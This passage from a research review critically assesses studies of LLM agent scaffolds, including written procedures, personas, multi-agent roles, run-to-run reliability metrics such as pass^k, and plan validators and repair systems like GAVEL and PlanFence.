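The success rates don't show that any one format is best. The benchmark has 536 conversations, so the standard error of a difference between two formats is at least three points if the runs are independent. Most of the differences between formats in the table are no larger than that. When GPT-4 Turbo was given all three versions at once, its success rate was 45.3%, about four points above the best single format. The three versions describe the same procedure, so if this gain is real, it comes from repetition or from one version clearing up an ambiguity in another.

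The gain from having any procedure at all is better supported, but it has a simple explanation. Annotators used the procedures to write the model conversations, and the goals that the judge checked came from those conversations, so an agent with the procedure had information about what the judge would check. This is fair as a test of a customer-service assistant, which has to follow house rules that it can't guess. But as with the added constraints in ALAS, the benefit may come from the facts in the document rather than their arrangement as steps. Procedures helped tool use most in office automation, shopping recommendations and travel, where Xiao and colleagues think models lack specialist knowledge. Giving one agent the procedure and another the same facts in random order could show whether the arrangement matters, but *FlowBench* doesn't include that comparison.

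### Users who leave the path

A procedure could also do harm by tying the agent to a sequence that the user doesn't follow. Shi and colleagues, whose *FlowAgent* combines a written procedure with software controllers, tested this with simulated users who strayed from the procedure. Some changed their minds or cancelled, some skipped steps or went back to earlier ones, and others answered a question by changing the subject.

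The comparison agents had the procedure only in the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o met the user's main goals with a plain-text procedure and with *FlowAgent*, on two public sets of conversations (STAR and SGD) and one built by the researchers' company, Tencent.

| Data | Text, ordinary users | Text, users who stray | *FlowAgent*, ordinary users | *FlowAgent*, users who stray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
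| Tencent | 62.5% | 18.0% | 67.7% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 4.6% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 7.2% |

*FlowAgent* handled straying users about twice as well as the text procedure. Its success rate still fell by more than half on all three sets, a decline that Shi and colleagues describe as "slight". That description better fits the share of subtasks completed, a more lenient measure, which fell from 85% to 75% on the Tencent data. The agents still did most of what the users wanted but rarely all of it.

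Every agent in the experiment had a procedure, so these results don't show that procedures make agents rigid. An agent without one might have failed just as often with users who kept changing their minds. Shi and colleagues also didn't test a purely rule-based system, the kind of design they criticise as inflexible.

This paper reused the three formats from *FlowBench*, with the same prompts. With GPT-4o and ordinary users, plain text beat both code and flowcharts on all three data sets. With Qwen2-72B, flowcharts did best on two of the three. Code did worst when users strayed. On the Tencent data, Qwen2-72B with a code procedure succeeded with 33% of ordinary users and with none of those who strayed. Together, the two papers give little reason to expect that one notation suits every model.

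Shi and colleagues also removed the controllers one at a time, using only conversations with straying users. On the Tencent data, removing the veto on forbidden steps lowered success from 57.3% to 55.7%, and removing the advance warning about unavailable steps as well lowered it to 43.8%. On SGD the veto mattered more than the warning; it accounted for eight points and the warning for less than one. The complete system's 57.3% is hard to reconcile with the main results, where *FlowAgent* reached only 32.0% with GPT-4o and 30.2% with Qwen2-72B on the same kind of conversation. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

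### Procedures that models write themselves

Writing a procedure by hand for every type of task is slow, so developers would like models to do it. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they could. Each model received a task and a list of possible actions, and had to write the steps in order and then mark which steps depended on others.

The researchers scored each answer against a reference workflow. A program first matches the model's steps to the reference steps by meaning and then finds the longest run of matches in an acceptable order. If this run has l steps, precision is l divided by the number of steps the model wrote, recall is l divided by the number in the reference, and the score is

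F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has four steps and the model writes five, three of which match in the right order. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The graph score uses the same formula, but l is the number of steps in the largest subgraph that the two workflows share.

GPT-4 scored 67.3 for the order of steps and 52.5 for the graph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview had almost the same scores, and all 18 models in the main comparison did much worse on graphs than on sequences. When Qiao and colleagues read GPT-4's weakest answers, they found steps that were too coarse to carry out or too vague, and correct steps joined by the wrong arrows. One task given to o1-preview called for a cool potato. Its plan was to look for one in the fridge, although it could have taken a potato from anywhere and used the fridge to cool it.

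A low score doesn't always mean a bad workflow, though, since there can be several good ways to divide up a task. GPT-4 wrote the reference workflows, in most cases from a worked solution, and the researchers filtered them and checked the test set by hand. Its graph score of 52.5 therefore shows how closely the workflows it wrote without a solution matched the ones it wrote with one. Two small models that the researchers trained on these references had graph scores of about 70 on the same kinds of task. On database queries, which were not in the training data, they scored 49 and 51, below GPT-4's 54, so they had probably learned the style of the references as well as some planning.

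Giving the workflows to an agent and seeing whether it does better is more informative. Qiao and colleagues did this with household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and with online shopping tasks (WebShop). GPT-4's success rate on the chores rose from 28.4% to 47.0% on one test set and from 27.1% to 40.7% on the other, and it needed about one and a half fewer steps per task. Qwen-2-72B started higher and gained three to six points. On the shopping tasks, no model gained more than 1.6 points.

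One of the small trained models, which had learned from successful runs in the same two environments, wrote the workflows that helped GPT-4. The result shows that a small model can supply a much larger one with useful knowledge of an environment, but not that a model benefits from writing down a procedure using only what it already knows.

The arrows may still save time even when they don't improve the result. Qiao and colleagues used the measured duration of each step in a set of tool-use tasks to calculate how long the tasks would take if independent steps ran in parallel. The calculated average time fell by a fifth to a third. As in Hu's proposal for running steps in parallel, this saving depends on the arrows being correct.

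### Templates extracted from earlier runs

Gao and colleagues, who found that teams could beat a single agent at equal cost, also tried to improve their teams with three kinds of notes, which a language model extracted from records of earlier runs. "Skills" were workflow templates that explained how to split up a type of task, organise the helpers and combine their results. "Tricks" were short practical tips. "Model cards" described what each available helper model was good and bad at. The main agent, GPT-5.4, received all three before it started work.

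The researchers removed one kind of note at a time to measure what each contributed. Each task had 50 examples, and higher scores are better.

| Notes given to the main agent | Reading many documents | Finding the cause of a fault | Writing a long survey | Broad web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.82 | 10.00 | 48.19 | 38.67 |
| All three kinds | 49.07 | 16.42 | 54.65 | 41.59 |
| All except templates | 47.65 | 14.56 | 53.98 | 40.66 |
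| All except tips | 46.21 | 14.00 | 54.00 | 40.50 |
| All except model profiles | 48.33 | 12.55 | 51.60 | 39.26 |

The full set of notes raised the average score by 4.0 points. Removing the templates lowered it by 1.2 points, removing the tips by 1.8, and removing the profiles of the helper models by 2.5. The profiles were thus the most useful notes, because they gave the main agent facts about the available models that it would otherwise have had to guess from public descriptions.

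A loss of 1.2 points on 50 examples per task is too small to be sure of. For example, on the task of reading many documents (first column), each version with two kinds of notes scored below the version with none, while the version with all three scored slightly above it. Perhaps the notes help on this task only when all three kinds are combined, but random variation is a simpler explanation.

The notes also helped other models. Gao and colleagues gave the notes from GPT-5.4's runs to four other main agents, and scores rose in 14 of 16 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nearly 11 points on the long surveys, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower on two of the four tasks. This is good evidence that notes from one model's runs can help another model. But the transfer test used all three kinds of notes together, so it is weak evidence about the templates alone. The notes also came from runs on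 the benchmark itself, which may make them more useful there than on new work.

### A shared plan that nobody could revise

In one experiment, a plan written by people seemed to make agents perform worse. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one of the simpler tasks, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The lumberjack has the axe, each log makes four sticks, and a staff takes five sticks and a bead that the wizard carries. No agent can see what the others are doing, so they coordinate by chat.

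Shu and colleagues switched off the chat and compared teams that had no plan with teams that had a human-written plan assigning each agent a part. The teams without a plan completed 22.9% of the tasks, and the teams with one completed 17.6%. The researchers suggest that an agent with a fixed assignment can get stuck waiting for a step that a teammate has failed to finish, while an agent without one reacts to what it sees.

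That explanation is reasonable, but the difference may be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 8 of 35 tasks and 6 of 34, a difference of two tasks in a single experiment with one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Still, the result makes a large benefit from the plan unlikely in these conditions. Another condition, in which agents had both the plan and the chat, would be needed to show whether the problem was the plan itself or the lack of any way to revise it. Most real scaffolds are closer to that condition, since agents can report a failed step to a main agent or to each other.

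### A role as a label

The simplest way to assign a role is to add a sentence such as "You are an expert in math" to the prompt. This isolates the effect of the role description, because the model gets no new tool, document or extra call. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used such sentences to improve performance. Several, including the *MetaGPT* paper, did not include a comparison without a persona.

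Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tested nine open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions in total. The tasks included mathematics, science, law and logic puzzles. Some prompts named an expert in the task's overall subject. Others named an expert that a language model had chosen for the individual question, in a field that ranged from broad ("history") to narrow ("Minoan civilization").

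Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result. As a moderately specialised expert, it improved on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the tasks as a narrow expert, twice as many as it improved on. Expert personas tended to help or have no effect on history tasks, but to have no effect or reduce accuracy on physics and engineering tasks.

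Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared experts in the right subject, a related subject and an unrelated one, and found that the match between expert and question barely mattered. Each step closer to the right subject added 0.2 percentage points on average, so a mathematics expert would beat a law expert on a mathematics problem by about 0.4 points. This suggests that the label does not work by bringing out the right knowledge, because the match should then matter a great deal. Each step up in education added 0.7 points, and each step from a broad to a narrow specialism added 0.8.

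Details that should have made no difference sometimes had much larger effects. The researchers told models that their name was, for example, Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favorite color was green, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. They measured this sensitivity for each task as

robustness = the minimum over irrelevant personas of (accuracy with the persona − accuracy without one)

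Taking the minimum will produce some bad results by chance. Suppose each irrelevant persona has a 2.5% chance of scoring significantly below the baseline by luck. If the tests were independent and uncorrected for multiple comparisons, the worst of the six colors would appear harmful on 1 − 0.975⁶, or about 14%, of the tasks, and the worst of the twelve names on about 26%. The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14% to 59%, so chance might account for the low end but not the high end. A separate analysis of the average effect, rather than the worst, also found that names and colors lowered accuracy.

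This matters for agent teams because designers often name their agents. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mention *MetaGPT* and ChatEval as examples. They tried telling models to ignore irrelevant details, having them revise an answer first written without a persona, and combining the two. These measures made the two largest models less sensitive to the details and preserved their benefit from expert personas, but lowered the accuracy of the smaller ones.

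Measuring accuracy on questions with one right answer could miss other benefits of a role. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 1,140 open questions, on topics from chest pain to interest rates, and 38 expert roles. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a generic expert role, and with detailed roles chosen by two different methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with no indication of which prompt had produced them.

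| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Safety | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.693 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.626 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by text similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.780 | 4.514 | 4.349 |
| Role chosen from a shortlist by a language model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.809 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The averages are nearly equal because a gain in depth and a loss in clarity cancel out. With the detailed roles, answers became longer and contained more caveats and technical terms. This helped with requests for advice, where the best role prompt scored 4.403 and the prompt without a role scored 4.376, but hurt with requests for an explanation, where the prompt without a role won by 4.435 to 4.330. Xiao, Liu and colleagues conclude that a role changes the style of an answer more reliably than it improves the model's abilities.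 Even the gain in depth is uncertain, because their judge was a language model and may have scored technical vocabulary as depth.

Neither persona experiment had models write plans. Accuracy is the quality in the table closest to a plan's feasibility, and no role improved it. A role might still affect a plan's style. For instance, a model told to act as a "cautious project manager" might leave more time between tasks, which could help or hurt depending on the deadline.

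### A role as a division of abilities and information

The roles in *AgentWorld* are more than labels, because the lumberjack has the only axe. Shu and colleagues tested the system on 35 of the tasks with parts of the setup removed. The full system completed 54.3% of the tasks. It completed 45.7% without what they call "asymmetric role information", and 29.4% without the documents that list recipes, monsters and resource locations.

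Removing the role information lowered performance by the equivalent of three tasks out of 35, which could easily be due to chance. Removing the documents lowered it by about nine, which is harder to dismiss but only just significant by the usual standard. As in *FlowBench*, the clearest benefit came from giving the agents facts that they needed and could not guess. The role information may also have been partly redundant, since the agents, if they kept their different skills and belongings, could still find out during play who could do what.

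Dividing the work in the game also allows communication errors that a single agent with all the items would avoid, since it would have no teammates to ask. Shu and colleagues collected 61 such errors by Gemini 3 Flash. In ten of them, an agent got its own role wrong or asked the wrong teammate for something. In another 23, an agent brought up something already done or settled, for example by asking for sticks after the wizard had made the staff.

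Nevertheless, a single agent with all the roles and items completed only 28.6% of the tasks. Shu and colleagues take this to confirm that the tasks need several coordinating agents. But each agent gets one action per round, and the single agent played about as many rounds as the teams did, an average of 28.0 against 26.4. A team of three could therefore act nearly three times as often, and a team of ten nearly ten times. The comparison shows that more agents help when rounds are limited, but not whether specialised agents do better than interchangeable ones.

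### What else goes when an agent goes

A common way to show that a role matters is to remove the agent that fills it. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) does this with a system that answers questions from government data. Suppose someone asks how many adults in the United States have high blood pressure. One agent makes the question precise by proposing an age of 18 or over and a blood-pressure threshold. A second searches public repositories for a suitable data set. A third writes and runs the analysis code, and a fourth writes the report. An orchestrator calls them in order.

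The researchers removed each of the four agents in turn and left the orchestrator to do the missing agent's work. A language model then compared the reports from the full and reduced systems on 50 questions. The table shows how often the full system won on factual consistency, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Model | Without the question agent | Without the search agent | Without the analysis agent | Without the report agent |
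|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.3% | 69.2% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 64.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 98.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 90.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | Not reported |

With 50 questions, a win rate between about 36% and 64% is compatible with no difference. The full system was clearly better for GPT OSS 120B and Grok 3 Mini, but none of the four agents made a clear difference to factual accuracy for GPT-4o mini. Montazeri and colleagues interpret the 42.0% win rate to mean that GPT-4o mini depends heavily on the analysis agent for factual accuracy, but by their own definition it means that the system did slightly better without that agent.

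The full system's win rates on completeness look more impressive, at between 63% and 100%. But for this criterion the judge had to decide which report better covered "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions", which are the stages the four agents carry out. A system that skips a stage will tend to lose such a comparison even if its answer is correct and easier to read.

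A more serious problem is that removing an agent also removes its instructions, tools and computation. The analysis agent has detailed instructions to inspect the columns, split the question into separate calculations and treat a result of zero as suspect. It has an environment for running code, which no other agent in the full system needs. It also makes extra calls to the model to work through its own task list, check its results and retry after failures. Without it, the orchestrator has to do the analysis on top of its other work, with less guidance and less computation. If the orchestrator also cannot run code, its failure shows only that a system needs a way to calculate.

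Montazeri and colleagues found that removing the search or analysis agent often led to no usable report at all, while removing either of the others mostly led to a worse one. The benefit of each agent was about the same for easy and hard questions, so they conclude that agents help more with managing the workflow than with difficult reasoning. However, a missing tool or missing instructions would produce the same pattern, because even an easy question about a data set requires finding the data and adding up the numbers.

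A fairer test would remove only the separate analysis agent, giving its instructions and tools to the orchestrator, along with enough calls to use them. If each call also contained the same text as before, the argument by Xu and colleagues about one model playing every role implies that the reports should be equally good. Any difference would have to come from changes to the text in each call, such as the loss of a clean context for the analysis or of a summary that leaves out the search. A second version could keep the separate calls and delete only the words "data analysis agent" from the prompt. The persona experiments suggest that this would have a small and unpredictable effect.

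## Repeated runs, validators and repair

Most experiments so far compare average scores, so they can't show whether a workflow template makes results more consistent. To test this, researchers have to run the same tasks several times and look at each task's results separately.

### Success once and success every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs on a task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, then:

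- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Pass@k is suitable when a user can try several plans and recognise a good one, while pass^k is suitable for unattended work, where nobody discards the bad runs.

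Both formulas describe a single task. For a set of tasks, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, calculate each measure task by task and then average, because putting the average success rate into the formula gives a different answer. In each of these three examples, the average success rate is 80%:

| Success rates of the tasks | pass@5 | pass^5 |
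|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Half at 95%, half at 65% | 99.7% | 44% |
| Four-fifths at 100%, one-fifth at 0% | 80% | 80% |

For the same average success rate, pass^5 is higher when tasks differ in difficulty, because the easy tasks gain more than the hard ones lose when each task's rate is raised to the fifth power. If every task either always succeeds or always fails, pass^5 equals the single-run success rate.

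*cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks and got nearly the same results each time. Astra fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its average was 87.2%, and its pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five runs, was 84%. If each task had an independent 87.2% chance of success in every run, pass^5 would be only about 50%. Retrying barely helped, since pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once, was 88%.

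On *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once over three runs, but only 14 in all three. Its pass rate at each difficulty level changed little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 6.5 percentage points, so pass rates alone would not have shown how inconsistent it was on individual tasks.

If c of N runs succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises its fifth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

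Running the same tasks more times also can't replace testing more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, while allowing for differences between tasks gave 7.3.

### How much agents vary between runs

The broadest study of consistency is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 165 research questions in GAIA and on each of 26 airline requests from τ-bench, the customer-service simulation that introduced pass^k. They left out the other 24 requests because an earlier study had found errors in them.

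One measure of predictability averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 0.36 if four of five runs succeed, and 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, so the score doesn't measure quality.

Consistency remained low across all 15 models, although the newer ones solved more tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of the explanation may also be that a weak model can be consistent by failing every time. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), for example, a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35.

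Results vary between runs even when developers turn off random word choice. Rabanser and colleagues turned it off wherever the model allowed it, which left causes such as rounding differences and changing server load. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 60,000 attempts at software repairs, in which single-run benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A scaffold that scores two or three points higher in one run may therefore be no better.

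Within the same scaffold, consistency across runs can depend heavily on the base model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a multi-agent data pipeline three times. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pipeline passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and had mixed results on 7. With GPT-4o or DeepSeek-3.2, it had mixed results on 21 or 22. Consistency also depends on the type of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on tasks where it should proceed than on those where it should stop, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern.

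A template that fixes the order of steps may reduce only part of this variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared tool calls across repeated runs and found an average similarity of 0.87 for their order but only 0.69 for their arguments, such as search terms and dates. A fixed order would still let the arguments vary. It could help more on the tasks Rabanser and colleagues used, where agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order.

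### Few reruns with and without a workflow

Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so their results can't show whether a workflow makes an agent more consistent. Few studies rerun the same tasks with and without a fixed workflow and report the variation separately from average success. ALAS's ten ride-sharing runs allow this comparison on one problem, where the relative spread was almost the same with and without the scaffold.

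*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) had the same model repeatedly execute a workflow as text and as a compiled program. The compiled version was significantly more stable by pass^k. It also kept its full performance under the strongest perturbations, while the text version fell to 80%. Both versions contained the workflow, so the experiment is evidence for using code over text but doesn't test whether having a template improves reliability.

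*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) tested four setups in which a model worked out its procedure from scratch on each run, and repeated runs disagreed on 38% to 74% of tasks. The paper proposes saving a successful procedure as a script that the agent can reuse. This should remove much of the variation on routine tasks, but a script that contains a mistake will repeat it every time.

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether fixed execution rules reduce variation without reducing success. It reports that the rules lowered token costs for every model, while their effect on speed varied by model. The paper also describes an earlier test in which such rules did not reduce accuracy, but that test included only about five to ten runs of a single workflow.

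### How a rejected plan becomes a valid one

A scaffold can also leave the model free to write its own plan and refuse to run any plan that fails a check. Ozaki and Patel (2026), in *SPIN*, built a planner for industrial maintenance that does this in four steps:

1. The language model writes the plan as four numbered lists: the tasks, the agent for each task, the earlier tasks it depends on and the output it should produce.
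2. A program checks that the lists have the same length, that the numbers run in order, that every dependency refers to an earlier task and that every named agent exists.
3. If a check fails, SPIN adds the errors to the prompt and asks the model for a corrected plan.
4. The program checks the new plan, and the cycle repeats until a plan passes or the retries run out.

The rule about dependencies rules out circular plans, since no chain of references to earlier tasks can return to its starting point.

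A precise error message doesn't guarantee that a model can fix the error. Ozaki and Patel tried the checks on 141 requests with five models. Llama 4 Maverick's valid plans rose from 98 to all 141, and another model's rose from 133 to 141. GPT OSS1 improved from 3 to 24 but still failed on most requests. One of the remaining two models fell from 138 to 137, and the other stayed at 105.

These checks cover only the form of a plan. For the family dinner, a plan that puts the turkey in the oven at four and serves it at six could pass all of them, although the turkey needs four hours. In a correct plan, each action must also be possible when its turn comes, and the plan must reach the goal without breaking a constraint.

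SPIN improved results as well as form, but it also has a procedure for stopping early, so the cause is unclear. One model call predicts what the first few tasks will produce, and another judges whether that is enough to answer the request. Across 261 requests, the number of executed tasks fell from 1,061 to 623, and the share of requests rated as accomplished rose from 63.8% to 70.6%. Average time fell from 198 to 144 seconds, although the models wrote about twice as much text.

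None of the reported ablations removes the validator alone. The accomplishment rate covers only the tasks that ran, so stopping before difficult later tasks could raise the rate. SPIN reduced repeated steps but did not clearly reduce failures to verify results or ask for clarification. Ozaki and Patel think this may be because the stopping procedure treats such safeguards as unnecessary.

### Letting software make the repair

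*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a household robot's plan would work. The software keeps a graph of rooms, objects and their states. Every action has preconditions and effects, so the software can apply a plan to the graph one action at a time and stop at the first impossible step.

Suppose a plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge. The check fails because the robot can't reach into a closed container. The rules determine the repair, so the software adds steps to go to the fridge and open it, then simulates the plan again. It can also add a step to close the fridge afterwards. Only when the rules don't determine a repair does the software send an error back to the language model, which gets a limited number of attempts, for example five.

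Wang and colleagues tested these two ways of fixing a plan separately. The table shows success on 100 household tasks, with the average and standard deviation over five runs:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.8% ± 1.5 | 41.2% ± 1.2 |
| Errors returned to the model | 55.4% ± 1.9 | 76.4% ± 1.5 |
| Repairs by software only | 67.7% ± 1.6 | 76.2% ± 1.2 |
| Software repairs, then errors returned | 88.8% ± 1.6 | 91.8% ± 1.3 |

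Software repair matched or beat repeated requests to the model, with one model call per task instead of about three. Combining the two worked best because each handles errors the other can't. In a second experiment with 500 instructions, a purely graph-based planner failed on every instruction that required an appliance. It could represent a washed plate as a goal but could not infer that the robot had to run the dishwasher.

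The gain persisted with stronger models. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GAVEL raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 38.6% to 99.4%. Planning time hardly changed for either model. GAVEL used no team of specialised agents, so the improvement came from software that modelled the task.

The same experiment supplies some of the missing evidence about consistency. With GAVEL, Claude Sonnet 5 failed three of 500 attempts (five runs of 100 instructions), so it completed at least 97 instructions in all five runs. Without GAVEL, it succeeded in 193 attempts, so it could have completed at most 38 instructions in all five. The standard deviation of its score was 0.5 points with GAVEL and 2.2 without. The small Qwen models in the table scored much higher on average with GAVEL, but their scores varied about as much between runs as they did without it.

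The experiments were easier than work in a real kitchen because they treated actions such as grasping as symbols, so a robot could not drop a plate or fail to reach a shelf. The 100 single tasks had the same outcomes in a more detailed simulator, but Wang and colleagues note that the graph doesn't represent whether a movement is physically possible.

### Repair during execution

A plan can be correct at the start and become impossible later. *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that places two supports and then picks up a beam to lay across them. If something knocks a support out of position, the robot has still completed the placing step, but the supports can no longer hold the beam.

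In LOGIV, a conventional planning program writes the plan, a second program validates it, and GPT-4o interprets the camera images. LOGIV records which completed action supplies each condition that a later action requires. When a needed condition no longer holds, LOGIV plans how to restore it, keeps as much of the unfinished plan as possible and validates the combined result. For example, if a bridge support is no longer in place, LOGIV puts it back and leaves the steps for the beam unchanged.

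Lu and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran each version 100 times on ten simulated tasks with a deliberate disturbance, such as moving a pot the robot was about to use. The same model controlled the robot's movements throughout.

| Version | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Movement model alone | 32% |
| Full LOGIV | 60% |
| No check of dependencies in the graph | 48% |
| Repair steps chosen by position, not by dependency | 52% |
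| All remaining steps replanned | 54% |
| Repaired plan not validated | 57% |

The 28-point gain from the whole system is clear. The effects of individual parts are harder to assess, because the standard error of a difference between two versions is about seven points if the runs are independent. The 12-point drop without the graph check suggests that the check helps, but the three-point drop without validation could easily be chance. Skipping validation had a larger effect on how often the system restored the disturbed condition, which fell from 72% to 62%.

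The version that replanned everything also repeated an average of 1.6 completed actions that were still valid, compared with 0.2 for the full system. This supports the ALAS paper's case for local repair, although here a conventional program wrote both the original plan and the repairs. On real robots, LOGIV raised the number of successful trials from 12 to 17 out of 30, a difference too small to rule out chance.

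### Current facts, outdated plan

Dividing work among roles creates another way for a valid plan to go wrong. Suppose one agent plans a shipment, the customer cancels, and a second agent takes over. The second agent may have the latest plan and know about the cancellation, but still ship the order because nothing shows that the plan relied on the old information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) reports on 30 trial workflows without validation. In 15 of them, the agent that carried out the plan had the new requirement but acted on a plan based on the old one.

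The researchers then tested an existing validator, S-Bus, which checks whether the information an agent has read is still current. When the same session made and executed the plan, S-Bus caught all 30 changes. After a handoff, it missed all 30 conflicts because it had only the new session's log, which contained the revised requirement but not the one behind the plan. When the researchers supplied the versions that the original planner had used, S-Bus caught all 30 with its rules unchanged.

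The paper's system, PlanFence, attaches that record to the plan. Before an important action, it compares the version of the information the plan used with the agent's current version and the information owner's version. If they differ, PlanFence fetches any missing update and requests one new plan. If the versions still don't match, it blocks the action.

In 30 live workflows with five agents, PlanFence completed every task correctly, and so did a central database that kept the same records. A comparison system that only refreshed its information acted on the outdated plan all 30 times. The test deliberately put this system at a disadvantage, since its agent refreshed only after choosing an action. When the agent refreshed first, it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks but completed none, because a separate auditor agent checking its work still had the old information and reversed the correct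 action.

A plan can be wrong even when its inputs are up to date. In a control where nothing changed, two of 30 recorded decisions were wrong even though they used current information. PlanFence relies on developers to declare which inputs matter to each action, and it can't detect changes to inputs they leave out.

### What a validator can guarantee

A bug-free software validator can reject every plan that breaks one of its rules, however unreliable the model that wrote the plan. This guarantee covers only the rules someone has written down and the facts the program receives. For example, a validator with a complete list of driving times can still approve a dinner plan that leaves the oven unattended if nobody has recorded that someone must watch it.

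Even a detailed rule book may not translate fully into code. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned the customer-service policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into 45 formal rules for 43 tools. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that software can enforce when an agent calls a tool, and two are stricter than the original, so they can block calls that the policy allows. Following the rules also doesn't guarantee that an agent completes the task. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that success in τ²-bench requires both reaching the right final database state and meeting conditions written in ordinary language.

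A validator can also apply the right rules to the wrong goal. In GAVEL, small language models translate the user's instruction into objects and goals before any checking starts. Of the 38 failures Wang and colleagues examined in the 500-instruction experiment, 21 came from errors in identifying objects, while only five involved a plan the robot could not execute.

Language models can judge requirements that are hard to formalise, such as whether an itinerary would suit a nervous traveller, but they can miss errors that a program would catch. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. The number rose to 88 when a symbolic validator returned the errors for GPT-4 to revise. When GPT-4 judged its own plans instead, only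 55 final plans were valid, and it had approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

Those 38 approvals probably overstate how readily GPT-4 approved first drafts, because it had already been able to reject and revise plans. Still, catching 7 of 45 errors gives d = 0.16 in the earlier checker arithmetic, which adds little reliability. Much newer models can have the same weakness, as Sourati and colleagues found with the verifier in their agent team.

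Using several models as judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Samani and Atkeson describe a study of molecule design in which every model tested underestimated the same quantity, so no weighting of their predictions could remove the error. They recommend measuring each judge's mistakes against a trusted reference on cases like those the judge will evaluate in practice.

A system without a reliable validator can limit its risk by asking for help. In KnowNo, a robot planner that Samani and Atkeson discuss, a language model scores several possible next actions. Its developers use examples with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the actions scoring above it include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If only one action scores above the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. This limits how often the robot fails across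 many instructions if new instructions resemble the examples, but it can't guarantee that any single action is right.

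## Failure records and reports from systems in use

Agent logs and developers' accounts can reveal problems that no experiment was designed to measure. They also show which designs developers trust with real work. However, they rarely include comparable systems without the template or the roles, so they are more useful for finding failures than for identifying what causes or prevents them.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

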